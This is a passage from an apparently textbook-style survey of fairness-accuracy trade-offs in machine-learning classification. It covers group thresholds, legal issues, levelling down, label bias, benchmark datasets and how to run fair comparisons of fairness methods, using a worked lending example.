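Lipton and colleagues then compared the covariance method with group thresholds on five public datasets. The ratio in the table is the positive-decision rate of the protected group divided by the rate for everyone else. The last column gives the ratio that group thresholds reached at the same accuracy as the covariance method.

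| Prediction and protected attribute | Ordinary training: accuracy, ratio | Covariance method: accuracy, ratio | Group thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 53% |
| Marketing response, marital status | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure, marital status | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100% |
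| Customer departure, marital status | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100% |

Thresholds came closer to parity than the covariance method in every comparison. But the covariance method is only one group-blind method, and on two datasets it moved the ratio away from parity, so these results probably exaggerate how much is lost by ignoring group membership. Lipton and colleagues also acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make the probabilities used to set the thresholds hard to estimate.

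### Why group thresholds are legally contentious

Under the exact-parity rule, the bank rejects some members of A who score 0.6 and approves some members of B who score 0.4. A rejected applicant could call this disparate treatment, which in US law means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The term covers decisions based openly on the characteristic and deliberate discrimination through a stand-in for it, such as the literacy tests for voters that Lipton and colleagues cite.

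The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests, or adjusting the results, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that fears a disparate-impact claim has little room to make an exception. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court required a strong basis in evidence that the employer would otherwise be liable before it could take such race-conscious action. In 2025, the court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

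Developers often use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the other features completely reveal the group, such a model should be no less suspect than one that receives the group directly. The approach also gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome.

They keep the legal and technical terms apart because a group-blind model may still commit disparate treatment in the legal sense. They note that people disagree about whether the law should ever permit open differences in treatment to reduce unequal outcomes. Their practical argument for thresholds is that policymakers can understand them. A threshold of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other is easier to argue about than a training weight, but it is also easier to challenge in court, which may be why a developer would avoid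 it.

### Equal rates do not settle who gains

If the bank is legally allowed to equalise approval rates, it still has to choose the common rate. Accuracy doesn't help it choose, because any common rate from 40% to 60% gives 70% accuracy.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Defaults in A | Defaults in B | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | 200 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
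| 40% of each group | 200 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| 60% of each group | 300 | 300 | 80 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

If both groups are approved at a rate of 40%, 100 members of A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. If both are approved at 60%, A keeps all its loans and B receives 100 more, of which 40 are repaid and 60 default. Whether those 60 borrowers are better off than if the bank had refused them depends on how defaulting affects them, which neither accuracy nor the parity gap measures.

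Raising B's lending rate and cutting A's give the same accuracy only because accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose a default costs the bank twice as much as a repaid loan earns. Without a parity constraint, the bank would lend only to people who score 0.8, which is 40% of A and 20% of B. Under exact parity, its most profitable choice is to raise B's rate to 40%. If a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank would make the same loans without the constraint, but its most profitable choice under parity would be to cut A's rate to 20%.

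The difference comes from the loans between 20% and 40%. For each applicant in group A with a 0.8 probability of repaying, the bank has to accept one in group B with a 0.6 probability. On average, each pair produces 1.4 repaid loans and 0.6 defaults. The pair makes a small profit if a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, and a loss if it costs three times as much. The same parity constraint can therefore help group B or only hurt group A, depending on the lender's costs.

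Group sizes matter too. If the score distributions stay the same but A has 900 applicants and B has 100, raising B's approval rate to 60% takes 20 reversals, while lowering A's to 40% takes 180. A program that minimises total error will therefore move the smaller group to the larger group's rate. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, but the entire loss is in group B, where accuracy falls by 4 points. If B were the larger group, the program would instead cut A's approval rate to 40%, and B would gain no approvals. A penalty on the gap creates the same tendency whenever the training loss counts every person equally.

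### Levelling down

Levelling down means equalising by making one group worse off without helping the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains the philosophical objection that less inequality isn't desirable if the only way to get it is to make the better-off group worse off. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) give an example in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If the medicine were shared equally, each person would get four units and everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight people.

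Levelling down can also be the most accurate way to satisfy a parity constraint. The most accurate way to give the bank's two groups equal true positive rates is to refuse about 70 people in group A who score 0.6. Accuracy falls to 70.6%, and group B receives no additional loans. Raising B's true positive rate instead would take about 82 new approvals and lower accuracy slightly more, to 70.4%.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, whose proposal Hertweck and colleagues discuss, would replace equal rates with minimum rates. If the harm is that too few people in a group get loans, the constraint should set a minimum approval rate, or a minimum true positive rate, for every group. With a minimum approval rate of 50%, the bank would leave A at 60% and raise B to 50%. Accuracy would be 71%, and nobody would lose a loan. But someone has to justify the minimum chosen. A minimum of 40% would change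 nothing, because the bank already approves 60% of A and 40% of B.

A rule can also combine parity with a floor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes one that requires equal expected benefit and sets a baseline for each group, so that the better-off group can't fall below its baseline. If the baselines are the bank's current approval rates, the only common rate between 40% and 60% that qualifies is 60%. In this example, the added protection doesn't reduce accuracy, but it results in twice as many defaults as the 40% rule.

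Hertweck and colleagues answer the objection differently. They argue that parity criteria test whether shortfalls from a theory of what people should receive land disproportionately on one group, and are not such a theory themselves. Such theories usually concern individuals, and every real system falls short of them. Hertweck and colleagues compare two sets of six workers with wages from €10 to €60 an hour. In one set, members of two equally talented groups alternate along the scale. In the other, one group has the three lowest wages. The lowest wage is the same in both, so a theory based only on the worst-off individual can't distinguish them, but the second pattern suggests that something is blocking one group.

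That is a good reason to measure the gap but a weaker reason to force it to zero, because a training program can close the gap by refusing loans to people in group A while whatever held group B back remains. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality carries this risk. They leave open whether a floor is enough, since that depends on whether a difference above the floor is itself a sign of injustice.

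### A parity rule in Meta's advertising system

A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice requires Meta to bring the audience that sees a housing advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. This is a rare case in which a company applied a parity rule at scale and outsiders tested the result. Variance, the measure used, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of the two audiences. If men are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. For estimated race, Meta must keep the variance below 10% on 81% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. Its system does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for particular viewers.

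Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's discrimination-mitigation system. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 racial comparisons without the system and was below 10% in all of them with it. But advertisements under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost 12% more. For a hair product that Meta's ordinary system showed mostly to Black women, the mitigation system reduced both groups' exposure to the advertisement in four of six comparisons.

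The study is limited because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated its composition from the advertisements that ran under the system, so the low variance is partly a product of the method. Another limit is that the two versions of each advertisement ran on different audiences, to keep them from bidding against each other. But the fall in reach appeared in most pairs and doesn't depend on the estimate of the eligible audience.

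The settlement's measure also allows results that few people would call fair. It counts views, so showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large advertisements equal weight. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company could meet an 81% target while leaving most views unchanged. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this. The gap between the measure and its purpose illustrates Narayanan's concern in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties are often only loosely connected to what happens to people.

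Levelling down was avoidable here. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. They recommend that future settlements measure the number of people reached and explicitly guard against levelling down.

### When the labels are wrong

All the accuracy figures so far depend on the labels being right. If some labels are wrong, a parity constraint can appear to lower accuracy while raising it.

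In the earlier case, faulty records list 60 good borrowers in group B as defaulters. Here we assume that group B has the same true repayment chances as group A, but that the records make 300 of its members look one step riskier on the scale. A hundred people with a true chance of 0.8 score 0.6, another hundred with 0.6 score 0.4, and another hundred with 0.4 score 0.2.

| Rule | Accuracy on the recorded labels | Accuracy on the true labels |
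|---|---|---|
| No limit | 72% | 70% |
| 40% of each group | 70% | 68% |
| 60% of each group | 70% | 72% |

Approving 60% of each group actually gains two points and approving 40% loses two, but a bank that tests its model on the recorded labels would measure a two-point loss under either rule. Parity therefore corrects the error only if the bank also chooses the right common rate.

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) showed in simulations with known unbiased labels that fairness and accuracy could improve together. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that for some kinds of bias, training under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. Intuitively, if good borrowers are missing from the records at random, those who remain are still a fair sample, so the true positive rate measured on them is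 correct even though the base rate isn't. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the two groups are equally qualified and that the bias affects only one of them.

Lipton and colleagues created this kind of bias in a study of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at rates within 1% of each other. The researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as "rejected" and trained on the altered data. The ordinary classifier then admitted women at 71% of the rate for men. The covariance method could raise this ratio only to 78%, and it rejected five women whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted. Group thresholds could raise the ratio to about 100% while losing less than one further point of accuracy.

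Equal rates were the right target there because the researchers had introduced the bias themselves. If the bank's group B really does repay less often, the same constraint makes the decisions less accurate.

### Limits of the data and limits of the model

Some researchers argue that the trade-off is negligible in practice even when the labels are sound. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could each help only a limited number of people. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, they report that adjusting the selection for each group greatly reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy.

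This result is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound. Rodolfa and colleagues aimed for equal true positive rates, which the bound doesn't cover, and they could use group membership when choosing whom to help. When predictions are imperfect and places are limited, many people just above and below the cut-off are about equally good choices, so swapping some of them loses little. A lender that must ignore group membership and equalize approval rates has no reason to expect the same result.

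A trade-off can also look small because the original model was poor. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues separate the limits set by the data from those set by the model. They define the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on a given data distribution at each permitted level of disparity. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, accuracy and the common parity measures depend on eight numbers: the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates in each group. The hard part is working out which combinations the data allow.

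At exact parity, the bank's accuracy limit is 70% if the model uses both the score and the group, and 54% if it uses the score alone. If a trained group-aware model reached parity with 65% accuracy, better training could add up to five points, but going beyond 70% would require more informative data. A model that starts at 65% accuracy with a 20-point gap could reach exact parity and become more accurate, even though the limit falls from 72% to 70%.

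## How to design a fair comparison

Wang and colleagues compare a trained model with the best that the data allow. Most experiments instead compare trained models with each other, and the winner can depend on choices unrelated to how penalties or constraints work. For example, one method may start from a better model or leave a larger gap.

### Comparing at the same disparity

Suppose the bank tries a penalty and a constrained training method, each at its default setting. In these invented results, the penalty produces a model that is 71.2% accurate with a demographic parity gap of 15 points. Constrained training produces one that is 70.4% accurate with a gap of 5 points. The penalty looks better to someone who reads only the accuracy. The bank then trains both methods at several settings and compares models with the same gap:

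| Demographic parity gap | Accuracy with the penalty | Accuracy with constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 71.2% (default) | 71.4% |
| 10 points | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 points | 69.0% | 70.4% (default) |

The penalty was 0.8 points more accurate at the default settings, but it is less accurate at every gap in the table. With other numbers, the same check could just as easily show that the penalty is more accurate.

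To draw a method's Pareto frontier, a researcher trains it at many values of λ or of the slack and measures each model's gap and accuracy. The researcher then discards every model for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining models form the frontier. The researcher should join two of them with a straight line only if the bank may choose between the two at random for each applicant. Otherwise, the researcher should draw steps.

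The settings have to cover the same range of gaps for both methods, which may require very different values of λ. If the values of λ stop too early, a method will look unable to reach small gaps. Adding more values doesn't always help, because a penalty on the gap itself can take a classifier straight from the full gap to none, as it does for the bank. The plot should also mark the accuracy of giving everyone the same decision, which always has a gap of zero. That accuracy is 50% for the bank and about 75% on the Adult census data.

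Some studies combine accuracy and disparity into a single score. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses the weighted distance from an ideal model with perfect predictive performance and no disparity. The ranking depends on the weights. Of the bank's two default models, the penalised one ranks first if the squared gap has less than about 23% of the weight given to the squared error rate, and the constrained one ranks first if the squared gap has more. Reporting a frontier instead lets readers apply their own weights.

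### The usual datasets

Models trained on the Adult dataset predict whether a person in a 1994 US census survey earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (2021) found that this cut-off is unusually high and that changing it affects how fairness methods compare. The prediction also doesn't correspond to any real decision, so nobody can say how harmful a false positive would be.

The COMPAS data concern real decisions but have serious faults. ProPublica, the news organisation that assembled them, presumably meant to include only defendants it could follow for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend. It therefore kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts precision but hardly changes the false positive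 and false negative rates, so it matters more for a study of predictive parity than for one of equalised odds.

Correcting the sample would not correct the labels, which record new arrests and so depend on policing as well as on crime. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises further objections by Bao and colleagues, including errors in how the data record race, and presents its own COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS.

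*Retiring Adult* proposed replacing Adult with tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Five of the tasks predict, respectively, income, travel time to work, public health insurance, moving house and employment. The 2018 data contain 0.6 to 2.3 million people per task, which greatly reduces the noise in comparisons. But these are survey answers from one country, and a good result on them doesn't show how a method would perform on loan applications.

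A paper has to state exactly which data and groups it used, because a dataset's name doesn't fully identify an experiment. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications. Nine papers used marketing data from the same Portuguese bank, with seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and grouping. Simson and colleagues ranked 13 ordinary models under each combination. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by equalised odds had an average correlation of only 0.04. Some disagreement is natural, since a model can treat age groups equally but not married and unmarried people. About half of the prediction experiments in the review did not clearly state even their input features.

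### Biased data and the meaning of a score

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied how far three problems with data can move a parity score from its true value. The first is a proxy label, which stands in for the outcome that matters, as an arrest does for a crime. The second is selection bias, which arises when outcomes are missing for some people, such as applicants whom the bank rejected. The third is that the decision-maker's policies can affect the outcome. If the bank charges group B higher interest, more of its members will default, and the data will then seem to justify lending to them less. Every benchmark dataset with a real decision behind it had at least one of these problems, and most had all three.

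Fawkes and colleagues trained three kinds of model to satisfy six parity criteria on 14 datasets. For each classifier, they assumed a small amount of bias in the recorded data and calculated the largest disparity that could exist in the true data. On the Adult dataset, with a classifier trained for equalised odds, they allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Under those assumptions, the true gap could be as large as the measure permits, so a good score on the recorded data gave no guarantee about the true gap.

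The lending example shows how a few wrong labels can matter this much. If the bank approves 52.5% of group A and 47.5% of group B, both groups have a true positive rate of about 70.5%. Suppose the records list 50 rejected members of A as good borrowers, but they would have defaulted. Then 5% of all labels are wrong, and group A has 230 good borrowers instead of 280. The bank approved about 197 of them, so the true positive rate in A is 86% and the equal opportunity gap is 15 points instead of zero.

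The approval rates don't change, so demographic parity was the most robust criterion in the tests by Fawkes and colleagues. Predictive parity was the most fragile. A demographic parity score is therefore easier to trust as a measurement, but demographic parity isn't necessarily the right goal.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors fall on the people who change the gap most. Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the only errors in the COMPAS data are offences that the police never recorded. If all reoffenders of the same race are equally likely to go unrecorded, whatever the model predicted for them, each race's measured false negative rate equals its true rate.

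A comparison of two methods may still be valid if errors affect both equally. But a difference of one or two percentage points between their equalised odds gaps is tiny compared with the effect that label errors could have.

### Groups and measures

COMPAS records six racial categories, but researchers rarely use them all. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that, of 59 publications that gave enough detail, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged them and one kept all six. Most ended up with two groups. Results for two groups may not hold when a method has to satisfy a limit for six groups at once, and the people left out belong to the smallest minorities.

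Keeping every group causes a different problem if the score is the largest gap between any two groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group thresholds in eight evaluations. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A rate measured on one person is either 0% or 100%, so that person can create a very large gap. One model had an equalised odds gap of 100 points across all groups but 29.6 points across groups with at least 30 people. For a logistic regression, group thresholds seemed to widen the demographic parity gap from 54.5 to 71.4 points when all groups were counted, but the gap among the larger groups fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points. Researchers can reasonably leave very small groups out of the headline figure if they still report those groups' rates and the uncertainty in them.

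In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much evaluation choices can change a model's fairness score. They trained 61,440 models to predict public health insurance coverage and evaluated each in 28 ways. Some evaluations merged all racial minorities or dropped small groups, and some used only part of the test data, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the highest equalised odds gap across the 28 evaluations was at least 90 percentage points above the lowest. Tiny groups probably explain much of that range, but a developer could still exploit it to make a model look fair.

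The choice of disparity measure can also determine which method performs best, since a penalty that reduces one disparity may increase another. A comparison should therefore evaluate each method on the measure it was designed to reduce and report its results on the other measures too.

A comparison should also report the rates behind the fairness measure. On data from the lending platform Lending Club, Narla's model at first predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. Group thresholds reduced this ratio to 0.97, close to parity, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

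### The base model and access to the group

Part of that rise may not come from the fairness constraint. The original model used a threshold of 0.5, while the software that set the group thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. This favours predicting the rarer outcome more often. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a baseline that maximises balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint.

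A fair comparison of fairness methods also needs equally good base models. On US farm loans, Narla measured a ranking quality of 0.94 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and 0.73 for logistic regression. If a researcher added a penalty to the logistic regression and group thresholds to the gradient boosting model, the thresholds would probably perform better even if they were the worse fairness method.

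Access to the protected attribute at decision time can matter just as much. As in the lending example, a comparison of group-specific thresholds with a group-blind penalty could largely measure the value of knowing the group. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) offers its post-processing method in group-aware and group-blind versions, so researchers can compare it with methods that have the same access.

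### Tuning, seeds and splits

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each at a 5-point gap varies between settings in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 50 random settings will be 2.2 points above the mean and the best of five will be 1.2 points above it. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new method and five for an old one gives the new method an advantage of about one point. Trying the same number of settings for each method is fairer, but one run may take a hundred times as long as another, so the paper should also report computing time.

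Results also vary between runs with identical settings, because training involves random choices such as how to divide the data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that each group's error rates can differ radically from one such model to another. When it combined many models trained on COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between groups was only about 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than many papers report. Choosing between a few individual models can therefore favor one that did well by chance.

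Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, makes a result repeatable but doesn't show how much the result would vary with other seeds. Narla noticed that the software for group thresholds gave different results in identical runs until its internal seed was also fixed. All the reported results then came from a single seed.

The researcher should split the data into three parts, training models on the first, choosing settings and thresholds on the second (the validation data), and reporting results on the third. Skipping the validation data can reverse a result. On a small set of student records, Narla's random forest was 100% accurate on the data used to train it, so those data were a poor guide to its errors on new students. Group thresholds chosen on the training data widened the demographic parity gap in the test data from 23.5 to 36.3 points, while thresholds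 chosen on held-out data narrowed it to 0.7 points. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, enforces its limits on validation data for this reason. Holding data back also has a drawback, because two other types of model improved less with held-out thresholds.

Before looking at the test results, the researcher should also decide how to choose which model to report. One sensible rule is to take the most accurate model among those with a validation gap of at most 5 points. If that model's gap on the test data is 7 points, the paper should report 7, even if another trained model did better.

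### Showing uncertainty

With 1,000 test applicants, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points, as large as the biggest difference between the bank's two methods in the table above. Testing both methods on the same applicants reduces the uncertainty, because only the applicants on whom they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 8% of applicants, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, still too large to establish a lead of 1.4 points. With 10,000 applicants, that error would fall to about 0.3 points.

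The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate such errors. The researcher repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the accuracies and gaps each time. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. This interval reflects chance variation in the test data but not in training. To include both, the researcher has to retrain with several splits and seeds and compare the methods within each. *Where to Intervene?* pairs its runs this way, matching the dataset, the type of classifier and the seed.

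A fair comparison should also account for uncertainty in the gap, since a method may look more accurate only because its gap slightly exceeds the limit. Jiang and Dobriban compare methods at fixed limits of 5 and 10 points and mark those that exceed the limit by more than two standard deviations.

### Unprocessing and the study by Cruz and Hardt

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that researchers underrated group thresholds because of two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually set the thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while rival methods left some gap between groups. The comparisons also included methods built on different base models.

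To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best group thresholds for any slack. Thresholds, randomised if necessary, give each group a set of achievable pairs of true and false positive rates. The program chooses one pair for each group to minimise overall error, while keeping the difference between any two groups within the slack on both rates.

They corrected the second mistake with a step they call unprocessing. It takes a model trained for fairness and chooses a new threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, with no fairness constraint. This shows how accurate the model's scores could have been without the constraint.

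In the lending example, suppose a fairness method lowers every score in group A by 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank now approves 40% of each group and is 70% accurate. Unprocessing lowers the threshold for A to 0.4, which restores the original 60% approval rate for A and 72% accuracy, so the method had shifted the scores without losing information. If unprocessing had recovered only 71% accuracy, the fairness method would have produced worse scores, and group thresholds on the original scores would have been the better choice.

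Cruz and Hardt tested five fairness methods, four of them with several types of base model. Two change the training data, one by learning a new representation of each person and the other by removing correlations with the protected attribute. Two are versions of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. The fifth, FairGBM, adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting. Together with four ordinary models, this gave 20 combinations, which Cruz and Hardt count as separate methods. They trained each one with 50 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings that control training, which produced 1,000 models for each task.

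They did this for the five American Community Survey tasks with four racial groups, for the same tasks with only the two largest groups, and for one medical survey. This gave 11 evaluations of 1,000 models each. In each evaluation, they unprocessed all the models on the validation data and selected the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then calculated its best group thresholds for each level of slack, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

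In all 11 evaluations, group thresholds on that one model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals. The design favored the competing methods, because Cruz and Hardt fixed their model and thresholds in advance, whereas a competing method needed only one of its many models to do well on the test data.

The most accurate base model always used gradient boosting, but on three of the five census tasks with four groups, it was trained with a fairness method. Some fairness methods even achieved higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient boosting, possibly because they used more computation. The study therefore doesn't show that fairness training is useless. Where the training helped, it improved the scores, and group thresholds could then produce any desired gap.

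Setting thresholds was also much faster. The two versions of the reduction took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available. Models trained with fairness constraints varied widely in how well they met those constraints on new data.

The result is less surprising given that group thresholds are optimal when the scores are true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt point to a theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro showing that thresholds are still a nearly optimal way to equalise error rates when the scores are only close to the true probabilities. Gradient boosting often produces such scores on tabular data. Others have constructed cases where thresholds are far from optimal, but nothing like them appeared in these datasets.

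### What the result leaves open

All 11 evaluations measured equalised odds on tabular survey data. Networks that work with images or text may produce less reliable scores, which would make the theorem less reassuring. The medical survey, with about 49,000 records, already produced wide confidence intervals. Several of the two-group evaluations were also too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On two census tasks, even the most accurate unconstrained model had an equalised odds gap below 1 point.

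A lender that isn't allowed to use the protected attribute in its decisions can't apply the winning method, and the study doesn't show which group-blind method comes second.

The study is strong evidence that group thresholds are hard to beat where they are allowed. It did not include adversarial training or penalties on a classifier's scores, so it covers only the constraint side of the choice between constraints and penalties. Hardt helped develop both the threshold method and the census tasks, but the public code and detailed results make it easier for others to check the work.

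Cruz and Hardt looked for an advantage from in-processing in thousands of models and did not find one, although there is reason to expect one because in-processing optimises accuracy and fairness together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still gives that reason for the older view that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off.

*Where to Intervene?* tested fairness methods on artificial records generated with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the data reveal little about any one person. Post-processing remained reliable, while methods that change the data or the training were more fragile. Post-processing might have had an unfair advantage because it used real held-out data to adjust decisions, so the researchers repeated those runs with data that met the privacy requirement.

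In Narla's results, group thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in only nine of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 points. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth disappeared with held-out thresholds, so measurement explains the failures more than the thresholds do. Where the original gap was below 5 points, thresholds widened it in three of four cases, so a bank with a small gap should check that an intervention is worth making.

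In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, applying seven fairness methods, including adversarial debiasing and group thresholds, to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five splits of each. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably between datasets and seeds. Adversarial debiasing and a method that learns fair representations often ranked well but could lose a lot of accuracy. The latter had performed poorly in the study by Cruz and Hardt.

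The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Simson and colleagues trained one model per method on each split (5,440 in total, including the baseline), so they could not draw frontiers or compare methods at equal slack. They also applied group thresholds to a logistic regression instead of the most accurate model available. Their results show that a method's default performance is an unreliable guide to new data, but they don't test the claim that thresholds on the best model are hard to beat.

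## What the experiments have found

Neither Cruz and Hardt nor Simson and colleagues compared a parity constraint with a penalty at the same level of disparity. Most other experiments compare penalties with one another. Only a few train the same model both ways, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the penalty weight.

### Penalties compared with one another

The largest comparison of penalties is *FFB*, a benchmark from before 2025. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, ten tabular and four of face photographs. They wanted to standardise data preparation because earlier papers had reported accuracies on the Adult census data that differed by up to 17 percentage points.

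The benchmark compared ordinary training with seven methods. Three penalise gaps between the groups' average scores, one each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. The others are the Prejudice Remover (mutual information), the kernel penalty HSIC, an adversary that receives the classifier's output, and LAFTR, whose adversary receives the output of an internal layer. The benchmark did not test reductions or group thresholds, so it can help a bank choose between penalties but not decide whether to use a penalty at all.

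HSIC gave the best overall balance between accuracy and disparity. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, and it did relatively worse on both measures on photographs. For most methods, a larger penalty weight usually reduced disparity. The exception was the output adversary, whose results were scattered and did not reliably move in either direction as the weight changed.

Disparity also varied more than accuracy during training, so the finished model's disparity can depend on when training stops. Han and colleagues made disparity steadier by lowering the learning rate in stages and stopping once the rate was very small. Across image networks with 11.6 to 126.9 million parameters, size had no clear relationship with accuracy or disparity.

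The HSIC result comes from plots that pool many datasets, not from a count of wins or a statistical test. To pool the datasets, Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and disparity by those of ordinary training. This works badly when the disparity under ordinary training is tiny, because a reduction of a tenth of a point can then look like a large improvement.

Several standard datasets have that problem. The table gives the demographic parity gap after ordinary training, averaged over ten runs.

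| Dataset and protected attribute | Average gap | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness in CelebA photographs, sex | 52.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Adult, sex | 16.7 points | 0.7 points |
| German credit, sex | 7.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Moving house, American Community Survey, sex | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The moving-house task has almost no gap to close. The German credit data have a gap, but there are only 1,000 records, so the gap varies too much between runs for a single good result to mean much. A dataset can also be suitable for testing one criterion but not another. On the employment task, the demographic parity gap between the sexes was only 0.6 points, but the equalised odds measure was 10.8 and barely changed between runs.

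More recent results make it less certain that HSIC performs best. In 2025 tests by Liu and colleagues, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest demographic parity gap at most levels of accuracy. The mean-gap penalty and the Prejudice Remover had small gaps at low accuracy, but their gaps grew as accuracy rose. This ranking is uncertain because the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is sensitive to bandwidth.

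*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) also reports a gradual trade-off, though its method is a penalty despite the title. On COMPAS, a penalty weight of 0.3 reduced the demographic parity gap from 17.1 to 13.2 points, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.8%. Several rival methods came within about one standard deviation of these figures, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

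### Equal averages and equal distributions

A penalty on the gap between groups' average scores can still leave their score distributions far apart. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how far apart they remain in *Retiring △DP*, whose title uses the usual symbol for the demographic parity gap.

They proposed two measures. The first, ABCC, is the area between the groups' cumulative score curves. It equals the Wasserstein distance. The second, ABPC, is the area between the groups' density curves, f_A and f_B:

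ABPC = ∫ |f_A(s) − f_B(s)| ds, for s from 0 to 1

ABPC ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. It does not measure how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, ABPC is 2 but ABCC is 0.02.

For the bank, the shares of the two groups differ by 0.2 at a score of 0.8 and by 0.2 at a score of 0.2, so ABPC is 0.4. This corresponds directly to an adversary's success:

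best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + ABPC/4

With an ABPC of 0.4, an adversary can guess an applicant's group from the bank's scores with 60% accuracy. An adversary that works well should therefore do well on ABPC, since it is trained against almost the same quantity.

The experiments compared ordinary training, a penalty on the mean gap and an output adversary on four census datasets, with ten random splits of each. Here are three of the comparisons:

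| Task and protected attribute | Training | Accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | ABPC | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, sex | Ordinary | 81.8% | 5.5 points | 0.42 | 0.071 |
| | Mean-gap penalty | 81.6% | 1.0 points | 0.22 | 0.033 |
| | Adversary | 77.7% | 1.2 points | 0.04 | 0.010 |
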